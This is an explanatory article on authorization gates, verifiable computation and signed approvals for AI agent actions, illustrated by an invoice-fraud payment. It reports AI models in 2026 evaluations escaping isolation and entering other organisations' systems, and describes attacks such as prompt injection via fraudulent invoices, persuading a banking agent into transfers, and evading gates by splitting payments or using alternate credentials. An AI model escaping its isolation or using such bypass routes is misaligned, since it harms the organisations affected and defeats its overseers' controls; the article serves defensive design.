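# Verifiable computation and authorization gates for AI outputs

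## From an AI's output to an effect in the world

An authorization gate is a component between an AI system and the outside world that allows or refuses each action the system proposes. Verifiable computation is a family of methods for checking that another party ran a stated computation correctly, usually without repeating all of it. The two subjects developed separately, in computer security and theoretical computer science respectively, but AI agents have made it useful to combine them. An agent here is a language model with access to tools, so its output can send an email, deploy a program or order a bank transfer. Whoever is responsible for the agent wants to know that each such action is permissible before it happens, and wants evidence of this that an outsider could check.

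An output is data that a model produces, such as text, numbers or program code. An effect is a change outside the AI system that follows from one of its outputs, such as a payment. An output has an effect only if someone or something acts on it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a security company in Chengdu, accepts that evaluation can concentrate on the quality of the content when a system only informs people. Systems that act raise the further question of under what conditions a particular output may acquire the authority to change something outside the system.

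### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company's purchasing agent receives an invoice for 48,000 euros from a regular supplier whose bank details changed last week. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or a fraudster may have written to the accounts department in the supplier's name. The invoice and everything the agent then writes may look the same in both cases.

The model reads the invoice, compares it with the order and produces text. Part of the text is a tool call, which has a fixed format. It gives the name of a function, such as "pay invoice", followed by an amount, a currency, an account number and an invoice number. An ordinary program around the model recognises the tool call and runs the function. The function has access to a credential, a secret key or certificate that the bank accepts as proof that an instruction comes from the company. It sends the bank a payment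 instruction with the credential attached. The bank checks the credential and the balance, debits 48,000 euros from the company's account in its ledger and sends the money on towards the account in the call. The debit is the effect in the world, and until it happens the tool call or the instruction can still be discarded.

The credential allows the payment, but it carries no information about why this account number is the right one. Uchibeke (2026) writes in *Before the Tool Call* that agents have "passwords but no permission slips". *Faramesh* (2026) argues that software that simply executes whatever an agent decides treats that decision as authoritative, which removes the distinction between proposal and effect. In *AIRGuard* (2026), documents and tool results may inform an agent, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize a side effect. On this view,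 an invoice and last week's letter with the new account number are information about what a supplier wants, but they do not authorize payment.

The gate therefore belongs between the tool call and the credential. Wu and colleagues use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which a gate can refuse an action before it takes effect. The check should come this late because a request changes as it becomes a goal, then a plan, and finally a call with an exact amount and recipient. For example, a manager who says "pay what we owe them" has not specified an account. A gate that checked only this request would not have checked the payment instruction the bank receives.

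### Four questions about one action

The company may want to know that the model it tested, and not a cheaper or altered one, wrote this call from this invoice. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write this condition as Output = Program(Input) in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The condition is demanding, but meeting it says very little about whether the 48,000 euros should be paid, because the right model, running exactly as its makers intended, can read a fraudulent invoice and propose the fraudster's account.

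*Does it satisfy the written rule?* A policy is the set of written, machine-readable rules that a gate applies. Suppose the company's policy forbids payments above 10,000 euros to any account that changed within the past thirty days, unless the file shows that an employee confirmed the new account by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. The result doesn't depend on which model proposed the payment, and it would be the same if a clerk had typed the payment in by hand.

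An authorization is a decision to allow a particular action or class of actions, made by a party with the right to make it. An approval is a narrower kind of authorization, in which a person authorizes one action shown to them on a screen. If the finance director has the right to approve a payment and an intern does not, the intern's click on the same button does not count as an approval.

A record shows what the gate released and on what evidence, but it doesn't stop a payment. It is useful afterward, such as when a supplier calls three weeks later to ask where the money is and someone has to investigate.

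Answering yes to one of these four questions doesn't answer the other three. Much confusion about "verified" AI comes from treating a good answer to one question as an answer to another.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, often 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs that give the same value. The company first writes the payment action in a fixed format, with the same fields in the same order and notation, because "48,000" and "48000.00" would otherwise give two hashes for one payment. The hash of that text is the action digest. Changing one digit of the account number changes the digest completely.

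Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The finance director signs the digest with a private key that only she should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this exact digest was signed with that private key. If someone swaps the account number after she signs, the check fails. The check cannot show whether she read the screen before signing, or whether a thief used her key.

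A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing it. A model provider can publish a commitment to a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and keep the weights secret. The provider then cannot substitute other weights and claim that they match the commitment. If an outsider could guess the data, a hash alone does not hide it. Anyone who suspects that a hidden amount is 48,000 euros can hash that figure and compare the results, so commitments to such data also mix in a random number.

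A Merkle tree extends this to long lists. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting values in pairs until only one remains. This last value, called the root, commits to the whole list. To show that one payment is in a list of a million, the company supplies the payment and about twenty hashes, one for each level of the tree, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. Logs use the same construction to expose tampering.

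In cryptography, a proof is data that convinces a checker of a statement, such as that the account in the payment is on the company's list of confirmed accounts. A proof system is sound if a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the bank could check it without seeing the rest of the list. Soundness covers only the statement, so if the fraudster has already got his account onto the list, the company can honestly prove that it is there. A proof of inference uses the same methods to show that a committed model produced a given output from a given input.

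Attestation, finally, is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. In a typical design, the processor hashes the loaded program and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The company could run its gate on a rented server and still show the bank that the server runs the version its auditors read. The bank would then have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's security.

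### Two lines of descent

The gate descends from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, in which a panel examined computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to get at other people's data. Its answer, set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

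One commercial machine of the time did not meet these conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. An agent that has read a malicious invoice poses a similar problem. *aiAuthZ* (2026) observes that the model emits a tool call whether the instruction came from the authorized user, from someone else in a shared channel or from a retrieved document, and that something must then determine whether this caller may take this action.

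The other line began with doubts about computers themselves. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) describes how "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". The supercomputers belong to a Solver whom nobody has reason to trust, and only the small computer, the Checker, has to be reliable. The Solver runs the computation and rewrites the record of it in a redundant form, so that if the claimed result is false, the Checker will very probably find an error by reading a few random places. For a computation of *t* steps, the rewriting takes about *t* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the designer chooses, and the Checker's time grows only as a power of the logarithm of *t*. A smaller ε means less work for the Solver and more for the Checker. A false claim has at most a one in a hundred chance of passing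 a check, so its chance of passing three independent checks is at most one in a million.

A Solver who knows which places the Checker will read can cheat by preparing good answers for those places alone. One remedy was to make the Solver commit to the entire record before the places were chosen.

For a long time none of this was usable. According to *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015), the early proofs would have taken thousands of years to generate and check. Interest revived around 2007, when companies had begun to rent computing power from strangers. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009; presented at CRYPTO 2010) introduced and formalized the notion of verifiable computation. A weak client gives a worker a function and some inputs, and the worker returns each result with a proof. Checking the proof must take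 substantially less work than computing the function. In the paper's protocol, the work of checking grew only with the length of the output. But the client first had to do a one-time preparation that took about as much work as the computation itself, so it saved work only by using the same function many times.

Their construction relied on a form of encryption that, according to Walfish and Blumberg, still required too much computation in 2015. By then, other designs were running as research software, often a trillion times faster than naive versions of the theory. One, Pinocchio, offered zero knowledge and let anyone check a proof, not only the client who requested it. Walfish and Blumberg acknowledged that none of these systems was practical enough for its inventors to raise venture capital.

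### The argument for gates

Put together, the two traditions suggest an argument:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate itself works, and nobody has altered it.
3. Its evidence is genuine.
4. The rule, or the approver's judgement, separates acceptable from unacceptable actions.
5. Someone trustworthy would notice if any of these failed.

Therefore, no unacceptable output takes effect.

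Formal results in the field are conditional in the same way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) contains a theorem that no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action the gate denies, provided that the gate is deterministic, contains no language model and is on every path to an action. The paper calls this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee", since the model can still propose paying the fraudster.

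The conclusion is also one-sided, because a gate that refused every payment would make it true, and the supplier would never be paid. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language and a gate for agents, treats safety and the ability to complete legitimate work as two properties that need separate checks.

Premise 1 requires every path from an AI's output to an effect to pass through the gate. It fails if the agent can use a company card number saved in its browser or a second bank key left over from testing. It also fails if an employee reads the agent's recommendation and makes the transfer by hand, because the transfer still follows from the output. A specification cannot rule out these paths. Wu and colleagues say that theirs does not establish that every path crosses the gate, and they leave this to whoever deploys it.

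Premise 2 rules out defects and tampering. If the database of telephone confirmations is down when the 48,000 euro payment arrives, a fail-closed gate refuses the payment, as it does whenever it cannot complete a check. In Wu and colleagues' design, evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory never counts towards a release. Paying the same invoice twice would be another defect. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues' test program faced 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single permission, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence about a small program running in memory, but they do not offer it as evidence about a bank connection in daily use.

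Premise 3 rules out stolen signing keys and forged confirmation records. Anderson's panel likewise assumed, for the reference monitor, that the system had correctly identified all its users and that other measures protected the premises and the communication lines. The problem remains in Agenra, even though its core has machine-checked proofs. Shivakumar and colleagues note that if an attacker compromises the directory from which the gate takes an address, the directory can return a wrong address while the gate follows its rule correctly. The same can happen with the supplier file that contains last week's new account number.

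Allen and colleagues point out that a system can guarantee that data came from a particular source without guaranteeing that the data is correct. An email from the supplier's real but hacked mailbox is genuine only in the sense that it came from that mailbox. For the argument to hold, either the evidence must also be true, or the rule must work even when some of the evidence is false, as a rule that requires a telephone call might.

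That makes the result depend heavily on premise 4, where cryptography helps least. One task in *Agenra* was to send the public part of a report to Alice, once. A policy that allowed only public data to go out still let the agent send Alice any public text. A further rule required the text to come from the tool that strips out confidential fields, but an attacker's document passed through the same tool also satisfied that rule. Excluding the document took another rule. The gate enforced every version of the policy correctly. Human approval does not solve the problem, because the gate checks that an approval exists and has not been used before, but not whether the reviewer's judgement was sound. The finance director's signature on the 48,000 euro payment would be valid even if she never asked why the account number had changed.

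If the first four premises hold, the conclusion already follows. Premise 5 is needed because keys leak, rules go out of date and engineers add a second route to the bank, so somebody has to be able to find out when a premise has stopped being true. A transparency log helps with this because it is an append-only log built so that outsiders can detect removed or altered entries. A witness, an independent party, countersigns the state of the log so that its operator cannot show different versions to different readers. Both work only after the fact, so the money may be gone by the time an auditor reaches the entry for the 48,000 euros, but the discovery can still protect later payments.

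## Gates that every action must pass

A gate for AI agents is a reference monitor for tool calls, so premises 1 and 2 of the argument for gates amount to the Air Force panel's three requirements. The gate must run on every attempted tool call, which security engineers call complete mediation. It must also resist tampering and be small enough to check completely.

These requirements are hard to meet together. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that runs on every tool call and contains no language model. The paper concedes that the gate resists tampering only partially, and that the part small enough to check merely matches the text of a command, which an attacker can get around. This difficulty is general. A program that compares text is easy to check because it doesn't work out what a command would do, which would take a much larger program.

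Shivakumar and colleagues take checking further by running Agenra's core as compiled Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about a program. They still have to trust the compiler and the application's description of what each tool does. If that description lists "update supplier record" as harmless bookkeeping, a gate with flawless proofs would let the agent replace the supplier's account number.

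### The payment at the gate

When the purchasing agent makes its tool call for the 48,000 euro payment, the gate first rewrites the call in a fixed form. *Faramesh* gives an example of three calls that send the same email. One has its fields in a different order, and another has a stray space after the message and an empty extra field, but all three are rewritten as identical text. This step needs care because a stray space that is harmless in an email can matter in a file name. Whoever writes the rewriting program therefore decides which actions count as the same, and *Faramesh* rightly includes that program among the parts its guarantees depend on.

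The gate then computes the action digest and evaluates the policy, here the company's rule about recently changed accounts. It must fetch the date of the change and the telephone confirmation directly from the supplier file. If it took them from the tool call, a model that had read a fraudulent letter could write that someone had phoned. *AID-Guard* (2026), a gate for agents that delegate work to other agents, prevents this by letting agents propose a call but not supply the identity of the person they act for, a risk rating, a credential or a report of the outcome.

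The result is allow, deny or escalate, where escalation refers the decision to a person with the right to approve. The gate writes a log entry containing the digest, the version of the policy, the decision and the time. It releases the bank credential to the payment program only after writing this entry, and only if the result is allow. The agent never holds the credential, because it could then bypass the gate by sending the instruction itself.

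Published designs differ most in this last step. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial system in which the agent asks for a decision, receives it, and then "proceeds or does not". This is enough if the agent obeys, but an agent misled by a fraudster's letter can act despite a denial unless a later component also requires permission. In *Faramesh*, the program that carries out the action will not run without a signed permission for that exact digest. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF by an independent inventor with patents pending, requires a second full check at the last point before the action takes effect. It covers the digest, the destination, the expiry time and whether anyone has revoked the permission in the meantime.

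Systems also differ in whether they log a decision before releasing it. Uchibeke's system signs its record before returning the decision but writes it to the log about 9 milliseconds afterwards, so a crash in between could leave a payment with no entry. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that designers are tempted to do this because requests queue up if every decision must wait for the latest signed entry in a chain. They propose saving the entry durably before returning the decision and signing it shortly afterwards, and they describe this as a security decision, not just a matter of speed.

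### A formal version and what it assumes

Uchibeke defines the gate as a function:

authorize(*T*, *P*, policy) → (*D*, *L*)

*T* is the tool call, with its name, parameters and context. *P* is the agent's "passport", a signed document that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. *D* is the decision and *L* a signed log entry. The function should have five properties:

1. Determinism: the same inputs always give the same decision.
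2. Completeness: every valid input gets a decision.
3. Fail-closed behaviour: an invalid, expired or suspended passport, or a missing policy, gives a denial.
4. Non-bypassability: the call cannot execute unless the decision is allow.
5. Auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

The algorithm checks that the passport is active, that it lists this kind of action, that a policy for the action exists and that someone has verified the agent's identity thoroughly enough. It then goes through the policy's rules and denies the call at the first rule that matches. If none matches, it escalates the call when the passport requires approval and otherwise allows it.

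Reading the algorithm is enough to confirm four of the five properties. The exception is the fourth, which depends on whether the surrounding software calls the function at all. Uchibeke acknowledges this and presents the result as conditional on trust in the platform. The formal result therefore assumes premise 1 and cannot support it.

The gate fails closed when a policy is missing, but it allows any call that matches no rule. If the payment limit is 50,000 euros and no rule covers changed accounts, the 48,000 euros go to the new account. The escalation step is described but not implemented in the reference version, so a company that wants its finance director to decide the case has to build that step itself.

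*Faramesh* uses a similar function that also takes the current state of the system, which can include budgets, counters and earlier approvals. Determinism then means that the same action, policy and state give the same answer. Without the state, a gate has trouble catching payments that are harmless individually but add up to a harmful total.

Fail-closed behaviour protects only against failures that the gate can detect. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components, a verifier for log entries, "verified nothing for fifty days while reporting ready". It had found no errors because it had checked nothing, so it reported that it was healthy. A company could guard against this by sending its gate a forbidden test payment every hour and raising an alarm if no refusal arrives.

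### What the tests measured

Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, with a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) succeeded. In 202 attempts, the model never proposed a transfer. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the policy at the hardest level granted no capabilities and set a limit of zero dollars, so no transfer could have gone through. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model does not change the gate's decision, which matters because participants often did persuade the model. It is no evidence that a gate can distinguish a fraudulent payment from a proper one. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

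*Faramesh* reports tests of the gate mechanism. On a single Apple computer, 64 concurrent processes sent a million copies of one request, and the action never ran twice. The gate denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed.

The paper also reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is 1 minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permission. Taken literally, this means that seven in every 10,000 attempts executed without one. The paper attributes the gap to malformed requests and to faults that the test program injected, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the zeros reported elsewhere. Premise 1 requires a coverage of exactly 1. At 0.9993, an attacker who can try often enough will get through.

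Das reports that all 58 tests passed. Many of them obtained permission for a $50 refund, changed one field such as the destination or the tool, and confirmed that the second check refused the altered action. Das states that the tested code is ordinary Python with no hardware protection, although the proposal's title refers to hardware enforcement.

The table gives the published times per decision.

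| Design | Median time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Uchibeke, hosted service | 53 ms | 1,000 requests; leaves out the journey over the network |
| Uchibeke, local | 174 ms | 1,000 requests; includes starting a separate Python process |
| *Faramesh* | 2.24 ms | Rewriting, policy evaluation and recording on one machine |
| Das | 0.39 ms | 5,000 runs inside one program; no network and no disk |
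| Oswal and Cadeddu | none | Private pilots; the paper offers no evaluation |

The fastest figures come from the tests that left out the most, so the table does not rank the designs, but it suggests that speed is not the main obstacle. Uchibeke says a tool itself takes 200 milliseconds to several seconds, and a supplier will not notice a delay of 53 milliseconds. But each measurement comes from a single author testing his own system. Two of the three, Uchibeke's and the one in *Faramesh*, come from authors who work for the companies that develop the systems.

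### Repeated, outdated and half-finished payments

Even a correct decision can lead to a wrong effect. If the finance department has phoned the supplier and the new account is genuine, the gate is right to allow the payment, but the payment itself can still go wrong.

The simplest danger is replay, in which the same permission is presented twice, whether by an attacker deliberately or by an agent that may retry because the first reply was slow. The remedy is a single-use permission, which the gate marks as used in one indivisible step. When Das sent 100 simultaneous attempts to use one permission, only one succeeded.

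Single use requires a rule for when two payments count as the same. *Faramesh* identifies duplicates by their digest. If the fixed form contains only the amount and the account, April's rent has the same digest as March's and the gate will not pay it. Das adds a fresh random number to every proposal, which solves that problem but makes an agent's mistaken second attempt look like a new payment. For invoices, the obvious field to compare is the invoice number. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets the designer of each tool choose which fields to compare, and returns the stored result when a duplicate arrives. By default it recognises duplicates for only 24 hours, so a later retry would make the payment again.

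Another danger is that the facts change between the check and the execution. The gate might check the supplier's account number, and the payment program might look it up again after someone has changed it. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. If the digest covers the account number itself instead of the supplier's name, the payment program doesn't need to look it up again. A second check just before the action takes effect, as in Das's proposal, also catches a permission revoked since the first check.

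*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes fusing the check and the action into one operation, so that nothing can happen in between. Its monitor uses a language model to label vulnerable pairs of tools in advance, and replaces those pairs with fused tools. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that this and two other defences together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12 to 8 percent on a benchmark of 66 tasks, which left two thirds of the flaws in place.

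The hardest case is an action that fails halfway through. The gate marks the permission as spent, the payment program sends the instruction, and the connection drops. The money may or may not have moved. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message does not prove that nothing happened. If the gate retries the payment, the company may pay 96,000 euros, but if it does not, the supplier may get nothing. Agenra avoids part of the problem by counting every allowed attempt against the agent's quota, even when the outcome is unknown, but it does not roll anything back.

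A better remedy is to give each payment a unique reference that the bank refuses to process twice, so the gate can safely send the payment again. The company's own list of sent payments cannot replace this, because it doesn't show whether the bank processed them. *AID-Guard* states the goal as one effect or a certified absence of effect, so a payment stays open until evidence shows which occurred. It also refuses a batch of payments that might only partly go through, unless someone splits it into separate transactions.

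Only some actions can be undone. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking, where the agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel room for a fee, but can never take back the confirmation email. A transfer to a fraudster is like the email because it can't be taken back either. *Cordon* (2026) discards an agent's unfinished file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, but it can do so because the changes are still in a staging area. So it is sensible to hold irreversible actions until everything else has succeeded.

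Agents are poor at sorting out their own failures. In the recorded runs examined in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), about one in four continuations after a confirmed partial execution left the task's rules violated. The gate cannot always do better. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) find that the shared interfaces between agents and tools usually do not show whether an effect occurred or whether anyone can reverse it. They identify four points at which no gate can give a general guarantee if it treats the tool as a black box.

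### Permitted steps to a forbidden result

The company's rule applies to payments above 10,000 euros, so an agent can avoid it by splitting the 48,000 euros into five payments of 9,600 euros. Uchibeke concedes that version 1.0 of his system has this weakness, because it evaluates each call independently. His example passport includes a daily cap of 25,000 dollars, but his rules are not allowed to use outside state, so they have no running total to compare with the cap unless the call itself supplies one.

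Rules that judge each call separately cannot prevent some violations, however carefully they are written. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a task in which an agent may change either a program or the address that receives its traffic, but may not put unreviewed code in front of customers. The agent may therefore change the address by itself, but not after an unreviewed change to the program. A gate without memory receives the same request in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. Checking the final result would catch the mistake only after customers had the unreviewed code.

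The gate therefore needs memory. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) sent 500 individually valid requests from one agent to two gates. The gate without memory approved all 500 because it checked each request in isolation. The gate with memory let two run on their own, began to escalate after three, and refused outright after eleven. This test shows that a gate can detect repetition, but not how often it would block legitimate repetition, such as a company paying 500 suppliers at the end of each month.

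Counting is enough for split payments but not for information. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends an outside message, both of which it may do. What matters is whether the message contains anything from the document. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) handles this by recording the lineage of everything the agent produces. If the agent makes a new item z′ from items z₁ to zₖ, then

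L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L is the set of sources behind an item. A summary of a secret contract and a public price list inherits both sources, and the gate can refuse to send it outside. The rule is cautious. The summary may repeat nothing from the contract, and the gate will refuse it anyway.

Some violations do not show up in the record of a single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) defines a failure as a set of runs, each authorized at every step, that together violate a policy. One of its policies requires that what an agent discloses depend only on information it may use for that purpose. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a confidential plan to close a factory, then orders smaller quantities from a supplier. Whether the order reveals the plan depends on what the agent would have ordered in a second run, without reading the plan. The gate has only the record of the actual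 run, so it must use cautious approximations such as lineage.

All this memory makes the gate larger, but the gate must stay small enough for someone to check completely. The memory is also a new target for attackers, because restoring an old copy would make used permissions look unused.

### Other routes to the same effect

A perfect gate on the payment tool achieves little if the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser. Das lists a command line, a direct connection to the service and a different plugin among the alternative paths, and adds that software cannot prove that the gates cover every path. *AID-Guard* requires the company to declare all the credentials, connections and programs that can produce the effect, and its guarantee covers only what is on that list. People have to draw up the list, and they are likely to forget items such as a second bank key left over from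 testing.

Shell commands are especially hard to gate because, unlike tool calls, they need not name their effects. *Tether* (2026) runs commands on a temporary copy of the files, observes the requests they make to the operating system and infers what they did. No method can reconstruct the effects exactly in every case, so *Tether* assumes the worst effects consistent with what it observed.

The alternative to listing routes is to confine the agent so that only one route remains. *Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent and passes everything that goes in or out through a monitor, whether or not the agent declares it as an action. The monitor can hold an effect back and release it later. If it blocks the effect instead, it has to notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as though, for example, a supplier had been paid. Complete mediation then depends on the isolation, and events in 2026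 gave some evidence of how reliable isolation is in practice.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models being evaluated in July 2026 got past controls meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026). According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, and Google confirmed this only after the other developers had disclosed their incidents.

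These cases support only limited conclusions because they happened during tests, mostly of hacking skill, and OpenAI says its models were running with reduced safeguards. A purchasing agent has much less reason to look for a way out. No one reported that an authorization gate had examined these actions and wrongly allowed them. The failure was in coverage, since four of the best-resourced AI developers believed that a boundary was closed when it was open. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, which any company can make. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old records after OpenAI's disclosure, so it had not noticed the gap when the incidents happened.

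OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If this is right, a suitable check existed but was protecting a different route. However, this is OpenAI's assessment of its own products, and detecting an unsafe action does not necessarily block it.

Even when isolation works perfectly, a person can act on what an agent writes. An accountant can read the agent's weekly summary and make a transfer by hand, without the transfer passing through the gate on the agent's tools. Research on gates mostly leaves this case out. Uchibeke excludes text that software only displays to a reader, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* does not count unsafe text as a successful attack unless it leads to a forbidden effect through the system.

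For payments, a reasonable answer is to put the gate in front of the bank and apply the same rule to the accountant, so that she also needs the telephone confirmation, whatever she read in the summary. This works because the money has to go through the bank. Much of what people do after reading an AI's text doesn't have to go through any single point. For example, there is nowhere to put a gate if the accountant is persuaded by the summary that the supplier is dishonest and tells her colleagues.

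## Authorization and human approval

A gate that escalates a decision needs an answer from a person. Suppose the gate refers the 48,000 euro payment to the finance director. A request appears on her phone, she taps "approve", and the gate releases the bank credential. The argument for gates now depends on her, because premise 3 requires the approval to be genuine and premise 4 requires her judgement to separate acceptable from unacceptable payments.

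### What a tap on a phone establishes

If a payment needs the finance director's approval, a log entry that reads "approved by a human" combines four claims. The first is that the approver was the finance director. The second is that she was present at the time, and nobody was replaying an old recording of her face. The third is that she consented to this exact payment, including the amount and account. Most readers will also assume a fourth, that she had a good reason to consent.

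Gervais points out in *What proof of human presence must mean* that sign-in standards already distinguish some of these claims. WebAuthn, the web standard behind security keys and passkeys, tests for "user presence" with an interaction, typically a touch, which can come from anyone. A separate test, "user verification", may involve a PIN, a password or a biometric match. A biometric match alone is not evidence that the sample came from a living person at that moment, so some systems add liveness detection. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that a phone's camera can capture a face during ordinary use. Its guidelines therefore also require a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, though this shows only that the person meant to sign in.

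Cryptography can supply evidence of identity, presence and consent. The company registers the director's public key. Her phone holds the private key and uses it only after recognising her face or PIN. For each request, the gate picks a fresh random number *r*, and the phone returns

σ = Sign(sk, *d* ‖ *r* ‖ *e*)

where sk is her private key, *d* is the action digest, *e* is an expiry time and ‖ means that one value follows another. The signature points to her phone and fits only this payment, and nobody can reuse an old one, because *r* is new. Nothing in the formula corresponds to good judgement.

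Companies were selling versions of this arrangement for AI agents in 2026. IBM describes a system built with Auth0 and Yubico in which a high-risk action triggers a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and the approver taps a physical security key. IBM presents the tap as clear proof that a specific person authorized the action, but Yubico's keys have no screen to show what is being approved. The tap is good evidence that someone was there with the key, but whether the message matches the transfer depends on the rest of the software.

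### Authority given in advance

A director who cannot approve every small order can authorize a class of payments by signing a token, a short file that the purchasing agent presents to the gate with each payment. Her token might allow the agent to pay confirmed accounts up to 5,000 euros at a time and 20,000 euros in total, at most ten times, until Friday evening. The gate checks her signature and then each limit. It must keep its own record of the total spent and the number of uses, because a copied token is identical to the original.

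Agents also pass work to other agents, and an agent that hands over a small job should hand over only a small part of its authority. One well-known construction comes from Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*. The gate holds a secret key *K* and issues a token with a tag computed by HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key:

t₀ = HMAC(*K*, token identifier)

Any holder can add a restriction cᵢ, such as "only freight companies" or "at most 500 euros", by using the current tag as the key for the next one:

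tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder passes on the list of restrictions and only the newest tag. The gate holds *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with the tag it receives. To delete the 500 euro limit, a helper agent would need the tag from before that restriction was added, which it never received and cannot compute from the newest tag. The purchasing agent can therefore narrow a token without contacting the director, and no agent can widen the authority it receives.

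Narrowing each token does not limit what the tokens authorize in total. An agent with a budget of 20,000 euros could give three helpers tokens for 20,000 euros each. No helper has more authority than the agent had, but together they can spend 60,000 euros unless the gate charges every payment to the original budget. Such tokens are also vulnerable to theft, because anyone who copies one can use it. The usual remedy is to name the helper's public key in the token and make the helper sign each request.

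Revocation is awkward because the director's signature remains mathematically valid after she changes her mind. Before each payment, the gate must check whether the token or any of its ancestors is on a list of revoked tokens, so that revoking the agent's authority also stops its helpers. Short token lifetimes reduce the dependence on this list. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, argues that a five-minute permission for one narrow action is easier to audit than one that follows an employee all afternoon. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a similar product, AgentPass, whose gateway keeps the real credentials and gives agents short-lived tokens for single tools.

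Delegation also changes what the log is evidence of. If the agent uses the director's token to make ten payments, the director has authorized all ten without seeing any of the invoices. Gervais recommends that records distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action taken under an earlier delegation, because the evidence differs even though both may be legitimate.

### Instructions that only staff can sign

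A stricter design gives the agent no general authority to spend. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) describes a system for companies in which staff sign the steps of a job before the agent starts. The agent can propose tool calls, but it cannot create signatures or release the next signed step.

Each step is a template that names a tool, fixes some of its arguments and limits the others, for example to a list of permitted values. For the invoice, there might be templates for reading it, fetching the record of the telephone call and paying. The employee's software chains the templates together from the last to the first:

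B_k = T_k ‖ 0…0

Bᵢ = Tᵢ ‖ H(Bᵢ₊₁), for i = k − 1, …, 1

Here Tᵢ is a template, Bᵢ is the block that contains it, H is a hash function and *k* is the number of blocks. The employee then signs H(B₁) together with *k*, and this one signature covers the whole job. If someone alters the payment template, the hash of its block changes, which changes the block before it, and so on back to the signed value.

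When the job runs, the system checks the signature once. It then releases one template at a time, after confirming that the block's hash matches the value in the block before it. A tool call goes ahead only if its arguments satisfy the current template, and the next template stays locked until that call finishes. If a fraudulent letter persuades the agent to skip the telephone record, the agent still can't make the payment, because the payment template is locked. Weng and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible probability of getting the system to allow an action outside the signed templates, assuming that nobody can forge the signature or find two inputs with the same hash.

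The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet hostile instructions hidden in the data they read. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 69.4 percent of runs for both DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5-Chat, and in 44.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The signed steps reduced the rate to zero for the first two models and to 8.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The remaining successes came from a task in which the attacker only wanted the agent to mention a particular hotel, and the system does not control the text an agent writes.

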